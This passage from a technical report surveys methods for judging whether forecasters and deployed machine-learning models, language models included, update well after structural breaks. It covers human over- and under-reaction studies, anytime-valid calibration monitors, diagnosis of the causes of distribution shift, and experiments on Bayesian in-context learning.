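The switch from over- to under-weighting came at a signal strength of 0.58, equivalent to a card that points to the right deck 64% of the time. Most earlier experiments had found under-weighting. Augenblick and colleagues point out that a survey of 21 papers with similar designs included no signal weaker than 60%, so those experiments had barely tested the range where over-weighting occurs.

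A second experiment varied the prior and found the switch at 68%. Participants neglected the prior modestly, which had little effect on the result. In a third experiment, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning after each made or missed shot. They gave shots in the first quarter about 1.6 times their proper weight and shots in the fourth less than two thirds of it. The benchmark was a calculator based on past games, so it is less certain than probabilities calculated from a card deck.

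If these results carry over to structural breaks, forecasters should learn slightly too slowly about large shifts and too quickly about small ones. For a shift of one standard deviation, a typical observation has a strength of about 0.9, and the formula gives it 90% of its proper weight. For a shift a quarter as large, the strength is about 0.2, and the formula gives the observation about 130% of its proper weight. But evidence about a break arrives in a long sequence, and participants who saw several cards at once gave them less weight than a single card of the same total strength. This could offset the over-weighting of evidence about small shifts.

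Market prices show a similar pattern. In a 2023 version of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues divided betting and options data into 24 periods by time to resolution, because news is usually more informative when the outcome is close. They then regressed average movement on average uncertainty reduction. Bayesian beliefs would give a constant of zero and a slope of one. The slopes were 0.81 to 0.95 for five sports and 0.68 for options on the S&P 500 share index, or 0.73 after an adjustment for risk aversion. All the constants were positive. Prices therefore moved too much when news was weak and too little when it was strong. For the options, the switch from too much movement to too little came about ten days before expiry.

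Averaging within periods was essential because the uncertainty reduction over a single revision is a very noisy measure of the expected reduction. Using it directly would have pushed the slope below one even for a Bayesian. An auditor who uses the method with only a few dozen series will have the same problem.

This pattern does not always hold. Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, describe over-reaction as more common in surveys of economic forecasts and under-reaction as more common in experiments on inferring a hidden state. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* suggests that people pay too little attention to several features of the evidence at once, so whether they over-react or under-react may not depend simply on its strength. An auditor should therefore estimate the slope separately for weak and strong evidence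 instead of assuming the direction of the error in each case.

The result can also depend on which quantity the forecaster reports. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2022), participants who received the same information for two tasks under-reacted when judging which hidden state was true but over-reacted when forecasting future outcomes. A rational learner can't do both, because its forecast follows from its probabilities. In the example of a shift from 0 to 1, its forecast must equal the probability it gives the new process. If a model gives the new process a 30% probability but forecasts 0.6, the two numbers are inconsistent, and the auditor can identify the defect without waiting for an outcome or knowing whether the break was real.

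## Monitoring the calibration of deployed machine-learning models

Most of the tests so far suit a one-time audit of a record. A machine-learning model that scores loans or patients may make thousands of predictions a day, and its operators want to catch problems as they develop. Checking the data constantly makes false alarms more likely, and the outcomes that show whether the predictions were right may take months to arrive.

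### How distribution shift breaks calibration

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is now used on. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from the patient's age. If the hospital starts admitting more young adults, the inputs change but the risk at each age does not, which is called covariate shift. If a new microbe appears that is especially dangerous to children, the risk at a given age changes, which is called concept shift. In label shift, sepsis becomes more or less common, but the mix of ages stays the same both among patients who have it and among those who don't.

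Covariate shift does not affect the calibration of a model whose probabilities are right for every kind of input, but many models are right only on average. Suppose a model gives every patient a 20% risk of sepsis, when the true risk is 10% for younger patients and 30% for older ones. The model is calibrated when the two groups are the same size. If older patients become 80% of the total, 26% of patients get sepsis and the model's predictions are six points too low. The risk within each age group has not changed, so there was no new regime to learn about. If the model had access to patients' ages, its failure to use them was a defect that the old mix of patients concealed.

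### A miscalibration that is cheap to repair

Label shift can make a model badly wrong, but the model can still be easy to correct. Suppose a lender's perfectly calibrated model sorts 6,000 borrowers into two groups. The overall default rate later rises from 5% to 10%, while the characteristics of defaulters and of non-defaulters stay the same.

| | Borrowers given 2% | Borrowers given 20% | All borrowers |
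|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults before the shift | 100 of 5,000 | 200 of 1,000 | 300 of 6,000 |
| Defaults after the shift | 200 of 4,842 | 400 of 1,158 | 600 of 6,000 |
| Default rate after the shift | 4.1% | 34.5% | 10% |

The model's average prediction rises only to 5.5%, because slightly more borrowers now fall into the risky group. The repair is to add one number to every prediction's log-odds:

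new log-odds = old log-odds + ln[q/(1 − q)] − ln[p/(1 − p)]

Here p is the old default rate and q is the new one. The number is 0.75, which changes 2% to 4.1% and 20% to 34.5%, exactly the new rates. The lender needs to estimate only q and can leave the rest of the model unchanged.

The formula is right only under label shift. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, points out that many different adjustments will match a new overall rate. For example, multiplying every probability by 1.83 would also bring the lender's average to 10%, but it would give the two groups 3.7% and 36.5% and turn a prediction of 60% into 110%. Tasche's analysis provides a check once some outcomes are known. Under label shift, the chance that the model ranks a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter stays the same (76% in this example, counting ties as half), so a change in that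 chance means the shift was something else.

How long a lender may take to make this correction depends on when the outcomes arrive. Once 400 new loans have ended with 40 defaults instead of the expected 20, the excess is more than four standard deviations, and the old probabilities become hard to defend. Before then, a lender whose loans take a year to go bad has a good reason for not having made the correction. The correction also won't remove faults the model already had. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that under label shift an error in the log-odds stays the same size.

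Some miscalibration is harder to repair. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested temperature scaling, a common method that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by one fixed factor, on models that classify satellite images. When the factor was fitted on clear images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on very cloudy images rose from 0.400 to 0.403. The method had no information about clouds, so this result is little evidence of how well recalibration would have worked with labelled cloudy images. An auditor should ask which labelled data the operators had, and when.

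### A test that allows constant checking

An operator who tests calibration every day at the 5% level should expect about 18 false alarms a year from a model that hasn't changed. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, presents a monitor called PITMonitor that avoids this problem. It starts from the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability the model gave to an outcome no higher than the one that occurred:

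U = P(outcome ≤ observed value), according to the model

For a calibrated model, U is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the values bunch near 1, the forecasts are too low. If they bunch at both ends, the model's ranges are too narrow.

Suppose the forecasts from both invented inflation models, adjusting and frozen, have a standard deviation of one point. Over the eight quarters after the break, the frozen model's U stays above 0.99, while the adjusting model's U falls from 0.999 to about 0.7.

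The next step is to bet against the hypothesis that U is uniform. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and, before each outcome, chooses payoffs that average 1 over the range of U. For example, a bet could pay 1.5 times the stake if U is above 0.5 and 0.5 times the stake otherwise. Such a payoff is an e-value, meaning that it is never negative and its expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. The gambler stakes everything each time, so the wealth after several rounds is the product of the payoffs.

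If the hypothesis is true, the chance that this wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Otherwise the gambler could plan to stop at 20 and expect to finish with more than 1, which is impossible in a fair game. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that, in general, the chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α. Because this bound covers all times, an operator can check as often as they like. CUSUM, by contrast, limits how often false alarms occur, and will eventually raise one.

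Both inflation models have a U above 0.5 in all eight quarters, so a gambler who began at the break would have 1.5⁸, or about 25.6, with either model. The alarm is raised in the eighth quarter for both, even though one model has nearly adjusted to the break by then and the other never will.

PITMonitor also has to deal with an unknown break date, and with models that were never perfectly calibrated. It works as follows:

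1. Compute U for the new outcome and rank it among all the values so far.
2. Convert the rank into a number p, which is uniform between 0 and 1 if nothing has changed.
3. Set the payoff for p in advance, using a histogram of earlier values of p.
4. Add a small new stake to the existing wealth and multiply the total by the payoff.
5. Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches 20.

The stake added at observation n is 1/(n(n + 1)), and the stakes add up to 1 over an unlimited record. Later bets start with smaller stakes, so they need more wins to grow to the same size. If the inflation break comes in quarter 41, the new stake is 1/1,722, and with the simple bet above it would need 26 straight wins, instead of 8, to reach 20. After an alarm, PITMonitor tries every possible starting date and picks the one after which the values of p are hardest to explain by chance.

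### What PITMonitor detected

Farran tested PITMonitor on a neural network's predictions for 10,000 simulated data streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after. It raised false alarms in 3.8% of streams and detected the change in all the others. The table compares its average detection delay with that of ADWIN, a widely used detector of shifts in the size of the errors.

| Change | Delay, PITMonitor | Delay, ADWIN | PITMonitor's average error in dating the change |
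|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden, affecting all inputs | 77 | 27 | 1.2 |
| Gradual, affecting all inputs | 189 | 27 | 6.8 |
| Spreading in three steps | 1,919 | 115 | 1,839 |

ADWIN was faster every time and had fewer false alarms (0.9%), so PITMonitor's advantage here is mostly its guarantee. ADWIN's false alarms would accumulate on a longer stream, and it could miss a model that becomes overconfident without becoming less accurate. Four other detectors, with default settings, gave false alarms in about 90% or more of streams.

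In the last row, PITMonitor tended to date the break to the strongest of the three steps instead of the first. In an audit, a date that is too late would make the forecaster seem to have had less time to learn than it did, so a defect may look excusable.

Because PITMonitor compares a model only with its own past, it can't detect miscalibration that has been constant from the start. It can also raise an alarm when calibration improves, for example after operators repair the model. After an alarm, the histogram of U shows whether calibration improved or worsened.

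### What a small calibration sample can't detect

PITMonitor adds each new value to the set it ranks later values against. After a break, this set fills with data from the new regime and new values soon stop looking unusual, so an alarm that doesn't come early may never come. Kuang and Xia (2026) avoid this in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* by ranking every new observation against the same fixed calibration sample from before monitoring began.

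Reusing one sample makes the ranks depend on each other. If the sample happens to contain few high values, observation after observation will rank near the top even without a shift. Kuang and Xia worked out exactly how much of this to expect. With n calibration observations there are n + 1 possible ranks, and if nothing has changed,

P(observation t has rank j) = (1 + number of earlier observations with rank j) / (n + t)

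If the data are exchangeable, the first new observation has a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding all nine calibration observations. If it does, the second has a 2 in 11 chance of exceeding all nine. Dividing the probability a gambler assigned to the observed rank by the rank's probability under exchangeability gives a valid e-value. The predictive rank martingale is the product of these e-values.

The method worked well with very small samples. In one experiment, the monitor tracked an image classifier's uncertainty, which requires no labels, while the classifier received heavily corrupted images. With 20 clean images for calibration, the monitor reached an 80% detection rate after 28 corrupted ones. An earlier method with a fixed sample hadn't reached that rate after 5,000. But a monitor has to be designed for the kind of change that occurs. The version designed to detect higher or lower values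 almost never detected values becoming more spread out around the same centre, while a version designed for changes in spread almost always did. This means that a monitor built to detect bias can miss overconfidence. Splitting the stake between the two versions covers both kinds of change and keeps at least half of what the better version would have won with the full stake.

Kuang and Xia also proved that no monitor of this kind can overcome a small calibration sample by running for longer. An endless stream of new data reveals everything about the new process and nothing more about the old one. The monitor can never rule out that the old data came from the new process too and were merely unusual. For a shift of μ standard deviations in normally distributed data, the chance of ever detecting it is at most

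Φ(√n × μ − 1.645)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and 1.645 corresponds to a 5% limit on false alarms.

| Calibration observations | Shift of 0.2 | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 47% | 94% |
| 40 | 35% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 64% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With 40 quarters of old data, a monitor will miss a shift of 0.2 standard deviations about two-thirds of the time, even if it runs for a century. The lack of an alarm is therefore poor evidence that a model is still calibrated.

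A second proof considers a stronger guarantee, that the false-alarm risk is at most 5% for the operator's particular calibration sample. A monitor that met this guarantee for every possible distribution would be useless, because it would detect any shift at most 5% of the time.

Both results apply to monitors that assume nothing about the old distribution. An auditor can get around them by testing whether the model is calibrated now instead of whether its calibration has changed. If the model outputs full probabilities, U must be uniform when the model is calibrated, so the test needs no calibration sample. With enough outcomes, it will detect any lasting departure from uniformity.

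### When true outcomes are scarce

Calculating U requires outcomes, and operators may have them for only a small share of predictions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, fill the gap with labels from a second model and use the few true labels to correct that model's mistakes:

estimated loss = loss on synthetic labels + average of (true loss − synthetic loss) on the labelled cases

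Suppose a model has an error rate of 12% on a large batch when judged by synthetic labels from a second model. On a small labelled batch, its error rate is 15% by the true labels and 11% by the synthetic ones. Adding that difference of 4 percentage points to the 12% gives an estimated error rate of 16%. A poor second model makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, so the false-alarm guarantee holds however bad the synthetic labels are.

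The monitor raises an alarm when it estimates, with a chosen level of confidence, that the average loss since deployment exceeds the original loss by more than a set tolerance. In one experiment, an image classifier's loss passed this limit at step 600. The monitor detected the decline at about step 760 with one true label and 15 synthetic ones per step, and at about step 800 with true labels alone. For a language model answering questions, the loss passed the limit at step 280, and the corresponding alarms came at about steps 500 and 530. These gains are modest, and the experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm by default.

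Averaging the error rate since deployment also makes the monitor slower to detect problems in models with a long good record. If the error rate jumps from 10% to 20% after 1,000 steps and the tolerance is five points, the average doesn't exceed the limit for another 1,000 steps. A rational learner that recovers quickly will never set off this alarm, but a defective model can go unnoticed for a long time.

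### From an alarm to its cause

An alarm shows that something has changed, but the same change can have very different causes. Prinster and colleagues narrow them down by running two monitors. One tracks only the inputs, and the other compares predictions with outcomes after reweighting old data to resemble the new inputs. In the sepsis example, an increase in young patients sets off only the input monitor, because the reweighting adjusts for the change. If only the prediction monitor raises an alarm, the relation between age and sepsis has probably changed. If both raise alarms, the new patients may be too different from the old ones for reweighting to work, but the relation may also have changed. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) likewise does not infer a changed relation from one failed attempt at reweighting.

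The inputs can also be wrong. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. The data suddenly show many users with no listening activity. These users may have lost interest, in which case more of them will leave. But the model would receive the same inputs if a failed join between two database tables had replaced their activity with zeros and they were no more likely to leave than before.

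Assuming the wrong cause can be worse than ignoring the shift. Leest and colleagues estimated the model's accuracy under each assumption, using the F1 score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and takes into account both missed leavers and false alarms. The table gives the average error of the estimates.

| What really happened | Assuming no change | Assuming users changed | Assuming the recording changed |
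|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed for half of users | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Their method reproduces both kinds of change on older data with known outcomes:

1. Use the data system's own logs to find faults, such as failed joins, outdated snapshots or changed conversion rules.
2. Inflict the same faults on the labelled data.
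3. Reweight the labelled data to match the current population, using only variables that the faults didn't affect.
4. Run the model on the result and compare its predictions with the known outcomes.
5. Repeat without one of the faults to estimate how much repairing it would help.

When data were missing, this method estimated the subscriber model's accuracy with an average error of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for reweighting alone and 13.5 for assuming no change. It also showed that the most visible fault is not always the most harmful. In one week of a simulated deployment, a changed payment code did more damage than a join that failed for many users, and repairing the join would have helped little.

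In week 8 of the same deployment, the method missed a sharp fall in the model's performance as the share of users leaving nearly doubled. The decline was present even without the simulated faults, and nothing in the logs or the unaffected inputs explained it. Leest and colleagues also assumed in their main experiments that the operators had identified every fault correctly, but real logs may be less reliable.

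An auditor should run this kind of test before debating how the model learns. If a broken data join explains the bias, the fault is in the system around the model, and the forecaster's prior is irrelevant. If the logs show no faults and reweighting doesn't explain the prediction errors, a structural break becomes more plausible, and it makes sense to ask how fast the model should have learned.

### Models that correct themselves

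Some systems adjust their predictions after every outcome, which makes their calibration harder to judge. Conformal prediction is a way to put ranges around any model's forecasts. To make a 90% range, it looks at the model's past errors and extends the range far enough on each side to have covered 90% of them. After a break, past errors are a poor guide. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, therefore update the range each time:

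new a = old a + γ × (0.1 − miss)

Here a is the share of past errors that the next range leaves uncovered, γ is the step size, and miss is 1 if the last outcome fell outside its range and 0 if not. With their step size of 0.005, a miss lowers a by 0.0045, which widens the next range, and a hit raises a by 0.0005.

For any sequence of data, the share of misses approaches 10%. If a starts at 0.1, the share after T observations differs from 10% by at most (0.9 + γ)/(γT), or 181/T for the step size γ = 0.005. This bound is 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 observations but 36 points after 500, which is about two years of trading days. The guarantee therefore puts almost no limit on the share of misses in the months after a break.

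In practice the method can do much better than its guarantee. Gibbs and Candès applied it to the volatility of 12 stocks. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, ordinary ranges failed badly in the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive ones kept coverage over two-year windows close to 90%. The paper displays only four stocks, all ones where the ordinary method clearly failed, but the adaptive method did well on all 12.

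A bad model can still have good coverage, because the rule reacts only to hits and misses. When a falls below zero, the range becomes infinite and can't miss. A model so poor that its finite ranges never contain the outcome would end up giving infinite ranges nine times out of ten, and so have exactly 90% coverage. In a milder case, the frozen inflation model could cover all eight outcomes after the break with a range of 2% plus or minus 3.3 points, while a model centred on 5% would need only plus or minus 0.3. The frozen model's central forecast would still be three points too low, and every outcome would lie in the top part of its range.

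An auditor should check both the width of the prediction ranges and the errors of the underlying model. Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, note that if a model stays fixed while the data drift, its ranges will grow. They also discuss Bastani and colleagues' criticism that the method may reach its target coverage by alternating between ranges that are too wide and too narrow. Gibbs and Candès's newer version runs several step sizes side by side and favours those that have worked best recently, so it can adapt faster after an abrupt break. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) instead revises the past errors used to build the ranges. The long-run guarantee of this method is unchanged because it depends only on the update rule, not on the quality of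 the forecasts.

Coverage can be suspiciously close to its target. Perfect 90% ranges would miss 1,000 of 10,000 outcomes on average, with a standard deviation of 30. With a step size of 0.05, the adaptive rule always keeps the count within 19 of 1,000. It can do this only by making some ranges too wide after a chance excess of misses and others too narrow after a chance shortage. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) studied this problem in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*. They proved that if a method must hold the long-run miss rate over T predictions within a margin that shrinks faster than 1/√T, its coverage at individual moments must get worse, even on perfectly stable data. With a slower-shrinking margin, a well-designed method can avoid this loss.

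The transition after a break has to be judged separately. In a simplified version of the rule that Gibbs and Candès analyse, the excess miss rate shrinks by a constant fraction at each step. Suppose that after a break the system needs its old 99% range to cover 90% of outcomes, and its miss rate jumps from 10% to 18%. The eight-point excess takes about 150 observations to halve with a step size of 0.005, and about 15 with a step size of 0.05. The step size plays much the same role as the gain in the Kalman filter. A small step size is reasonable if earlier data gave little sign of abrupt change, and the operators should be able to show that they chose it for that reason.

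To separate the effect of the adjustment from that of the model, an auditor can apply the same adjustment rule, with the same step size, to a benchmark learner's forecasts and run both systems on data spanning the break. If outcomes fall outside both systems' ranges equally often, but the audited system's ranges are much wider for much longer, the adjustment is compensating for a model that learns too slowly.

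## Experiments with breaks the auditor creates

Most of the tests so far rely on a guess about the process behind the data, and with the right guess almost any forecast can look rational. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people respond to AI recommendations, includes the general argument that if nobody knows how likely the evidence was under each hypothesis, Bayes' rule can justify moving from any probability to any other, as long as neither is 0 or 1. For example, a forecaster that jumps from 20% to 60% after one reading is rational if it had reason to think the reading was six times as likely under the new regime. An auditor with only historical data may be unable to rule out such a reason.

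An auditor who generates the data sets the size and date of the break, the noise and the break rate, and can therefore calculate what a perfect Bayesian with the same information as the model would forecast after every observation.

### Designing the experiment

The experiment works as follows:

1. Choose the process, the noise, the size of the shift and the break rate, and write them down.
2. Generate a series without a break, then make a copy with a break added at a random date.
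3. Give the model the break rate, either by stating it, by showing finished examples or by training the model on series that break at that rate.
4. Run the audited model and a benchmark learner, such as a changepoint learner, on both copies, one observation at a time.
5. Compare how fast they adjust, how much bias remains at each step, and how uncertain they say they are.
6. Repeat with other shifts, noise levels and break rates.

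In the second step, the two copies should have identical noise. In many data generators, switching on a break also changes the random numbers used for the rest of the series. *SynForecast* (Sprangers, Challu and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that avoids this by drawing the breaks from a separate stream of random numbers. Any difference between the model's forecasts for the two copies then comes from the break. If the model is a filter with a gain of 0.2 and the shift is 1, the forecasts differ by 0.2 after one observation and 0.36 after two, whatever the noise, so the auditor can calculate the gain from a single pair. Most models' response to a break depends on the noise, so the auditor needs many pairs.

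Running the benchmark on the same series also controls for bad luck, because any misleading data just after the break will skew the benchmark's predictions too.

Training the model on the break rate changes the model, so the experiment tests the training procedure instead of the version in use.

### Placebo series

The copies without a break serve as placebos that reveal which models overreact. *Position* (2026), a critique of general-purpose forecasting models, proposes measuring adaptability primarily by time-to-recovery, the number of observations a model needs after a break to return to its baseline error. Used alone, this measure favors models that adjust sharply after every surprise. The table compares three filters when the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the level sometimes shifts up or down by 1. The last two columns give the extra squared error per period, relative to a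 forecaster that always knows the level.

| Gain | Bias four observations after a shift | Extra error, one break per 100 periods | Extra error, one break per 20 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The filter with a gain of 0.6 recovers fastest, but it is much less accurate overall than the one with a gain of 0.2 because it reacts to noise in every calm period. On a placebo series, its forecasts vary around the true level with a standard deviation of 0.65, about twice as much as with a gain of 0.2. The slowest filter is the best of the three when breaks are rare and the worst when they are common, so the auditor can't judge a filter's speed without first setting a break rate. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring false detections as well as the detection rate and speed of response, on data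 that mix calm stretches with sharp and gradual shifts.

Each series needs a fresh session. Otherwise a model that expects breaks in 5% of series could notice that half of them break.

Placebos can also reveal inertia unrelated to evidence. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), language models chose repeatedly between two options that were rewarded equally often. Under one setting, Gemini 2.5 chose the first option 61% of the time on average, with a standard deviation across runs of 44 percentage points. That is close to the maximum possible, so in most runs the model must have stuck almost entirely to one option. For people, the standard deviation was 18 points. This habit didn't reduce the models' expected rewards because both options were equally good, but after a break it would look like slow learning.

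### What people do when they know the break rate

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, ran this kind of experiment on people. Participants saw red and blue balls drawn one at a time from an urn that contained mostly red balls. Before each draw, the experiment might switch permanently to an urn with mostly blue balls. The participants knew the mix in each urn and the probability q of a switch. If d is how much likelier a blue ball is from the blue urn than from the red one, the correct odds of a switch after a blue ball are

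new odds = d × (old odds + q) / (1 − q)

After a red ball, the formula divides by d instead of multiplying. The old odds start at zero.

How much a blue ball on the first draw should raise the probability of a switch depends heavily on the condition. In the noisiest and most stable condition, where the urns were 60% and 40% red and q was 2%, it should raise the probability to 3%. In the clearest and least stable condition, where the urns were 90% and 10% red and q was 20%, it should raise the probability to 69%.

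In the first study, 40 people each gave probabilities for 18 series of ten balls, covering three urn mixes and four switch probabilities. Their answers differed from the correct ones by an average of 17 percentage points. After blue balls, they revised too little in 11 of the 12 conditions. The median revision was 11.6 points in the clearest and least stable condition, when it should have been 23.1, and 2.2 points in the noisiest and most stable one, when it should have been 5.6. Massey and Wu conclude that people distinguished too little between the two conditions. That is true of the difference in percentage points, but the ratio between people's two revisions was slightly larger than the ratio between the correct ones.

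Massey and Wu's fitted model is better evidence. It estimates how much weight people gave to the clarity of the balls and to the switch probability, where 1 is correct. The weight on clarity was 1.78 for the noisiest urns and 0.78 for the clearest, so people acted as if d were 2.1 instead of 1.5 in the noisy case and 5.5 instead of 9 in the clear one. The weight on the switch probability was 1.69 when the probability was 2% and 0.50 when it was 20%. Massey and Wu call this system neglect, because people attend mainly to the signals and too little to the system that produces them. People therefore tend to under-react in unstable settings with clear signals and over-react in stable settings with noisy ones.

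The second study, with 32 people, tested whether random mistakes could explain the pattern. Massey and Wu chose series that had nearly the same correct answer in different conditions, so random mistakes should affect them equally. For example, three red balls followed by three blue ones look like a switch, and with urns of 60% and 40% and a switch probability of 5%, the correct probability of a switch is 41%. The series red, red, blue, red, blue, red looks much less like a switch, but with urns of 80% and 20% and a switch probability of 15%, the correct answer is also 41%. People tended to overestimate the probability in stable, noisy settings like the first example and underestimate it in unstable, clear settings like the second, and 29 of the 32 mostly followed the predicted pattern.

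In the third study, 50 people predicted the color of the next ball and changed their predictions 42% more often than a Bayesian would. Massey and Wu also calculated the correct probability of a switch when people first predicted blue. The best rule is to predict blue when this probability is above 50%, but it averaged 11% in the most stable and noisy condition and 90% in the least stable and clearest one. The 90% overstates the under-reaction, because the first blue ball in that condition raises the probability that the next ball will come from the blue urn from 20–23% to at least 75%, so even a perfect Bayesian would skip past 50%. Such a jump can't explain the 11%, which is below 50%.

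People over-reacted overall when predicting balls but under-reacted when stating probabilities. An auditor could therefore reach opposite conclusions about a model depending on the test condition or the type of answer requested.

### Do language models update like Bayesians?

A language model can learn from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this learning with the martingale property. They showed a model 50 coin flips and let it generate more. The generated flips contain no new information about the coin, so on average they shouldn't change the model's forecast.

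Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Most models passed over 25 generated flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more common over 100 flips. On normally distributed numbers, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main setting, and GPT-3.5 deviated from the Bayesian reference in other settings. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. But they note that small errors at each step accumulate over a long run of generated data, so failures over long runs are a weaker guide to how a model handles real evidence.

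Their test applies only to data whose order carries no information, which excludes data with breaks. A learner that expects a 5% chance of a permanent shift from 0 to 1 at each step should forecast 0.05 for the next observation and 0.40 for the tenth, and it would fail the test even though these forecasts are rational.

A later paper, *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025), gives a more favorable picture of how models update. It found that models often start with biased beliefs about a coin but then update broadly as Bayes' rule requires. The flips in the prompt also outweighed explicit statements about the coin's bias. If the same is true of break rates, an auditor who writes "breaks occur in 5% of quarters" can't assume that the model will use 5%. Showing the model finished series in which breaks occur at that rate may work better.

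Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, tracked seven models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families over 100 flips. Starting from a uniform prior, the correct probability of heads after each flip is

(1 + number of heads) / (2 + number of flips)

Small models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%. Larger models separated the coins better, but their estimates often moved too far toward 0% or 100%. These extreme estimates may not be over-reaction, because the prompt asked the models to predict the next flip, and Samanta and colleagues treated the probability a model gave to the answer "heads" as its belief. If a model estimates a 75% chance of heads, it will be right most often by answering "heads" every time. An auditor should ask for the probability itself, or check that the model's answers match its stated probabilities.

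In another of their tasks, models saw 50 film ratings and had to infer which of four types of user had given them. Larger models were better at inferring the type, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions of the user's next rating. Small models also sometimes gave visibly different forecasts when they received the same flips all at once instead of one at a time, so the auditor should present data the way the model receives them in use.

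Larger models seem to update their beliefs better, but a large model can still make too little use of evidence. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues found in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* that updates became more consistent with Bayes' rule as models grew. But Ilanyan and Jain found in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* that Llama 3.1 70B made too little use of opponents' actions in poker. Its beliefs were slightly closer to what the cards alone implied than to what the cards and the betting implied together.

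### Language models after a break

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave a small version of Llama 3.2 a thousand random numbers averaging 300, then switched the average to 700, keeping the standard deviation at 100. The model's average forecast quickly settled near 700. A changepoint learner is the fairer benchmark for this result, since it would detect a shift of four standard deviations almost at once. A Bayesian learner that assumes breaks never happen would still forecast 336 after a hundred new numbers, so the model seems to over-react by comparison.

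The model's stated uncertainty recovered more slowly. Its range of forecasts widened after the switch, as it should, but took well over a hundred numbers to return to normal. A learner that had identified the break would need only about 30 numbers to bring its range within roughly 5% of the right width. By this standard the model stayed too uncertain, unless it had reason to expect another break soon.

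Breaks are harder to recognize when the feedback is noisy. In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had three models choose between two planets 250 times. One planet usually gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, but the odds reversed or became equal several times. They told the models in the prompt that changes might occur, but not how often. The table shows the results when the order of changes was random. Regret is the expected loss from choosing the worse planet in the 20 trials after a change.

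| | Switched after a loss | Trials before leaving the old best planet | Regret (coins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 27.4 | 460 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 10.1 | 317 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 10.9 | 369 |
| People | 50% | 2.9 | 354 |

Wang and colleagues describe the models as rigid, and DeepSeek-V3.2 clearly was. The evidence that the other two were rigid is weaker. A player who is 90% sure of having the better planet should still be 69% sure after one loss, so staying is often correct. People switched after half of their losses, and their regret was higher than Gemini's. With a Bayesian benchmark, the study could have distinguished too little switching by the models from too much switching by people.

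Two details of the design also make the comparison less clear. Players who chose the better planet often enough triggered the next change, so fast learners faced more changes. No state lasted longer than 16 trials, so an average of 27 trials must include some after the odds had changed again, when the old planet may have been best again. An auditor can avoid both problems by setting the break dates in advance and stopping the count at the next break.

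Other tests confirm that models differ widely. In *CogJev* (2026), one model chose the new best option in 42% of the first five trials after a reversal and in 91% of trials 15 to 19, while another was still choosing it in only 43% of those later trials. A model called Minitaur chose the same option in all 800 trials, although the probability it gave that option varied between 56% and 93%. Its choices alone would not have shown this variation.

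Models did better on a card-sorting task in which the rule changed without notice. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), every model except DeepSeek found the first rule in fewer rounds than people, and most appeared to adapt faster to feedback. Feedback in card sorting is normally reliable, so a single error is strong evidence of a new rule. Models may therefore be good at noticing obvious breaks and still handle noisy ones badly.

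### Training a model to expect breaks

Training can bring a model very close to the Bayesian ideal. In *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on series of 30 observations. In each series, the relation between two quantities changed once, at a random point between the 10th and the 20th observation. On 5,000 new series, the models closely matched a Bayesian predictor that averages over all possible dates of the change.

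Before the break, these models forecast less accurately than one that knew the break date, because they had to hedge in case the break had already happened. An auditor should expect this loss from any good learner and subtract it by comparing the model with the benchmark on placebo series.

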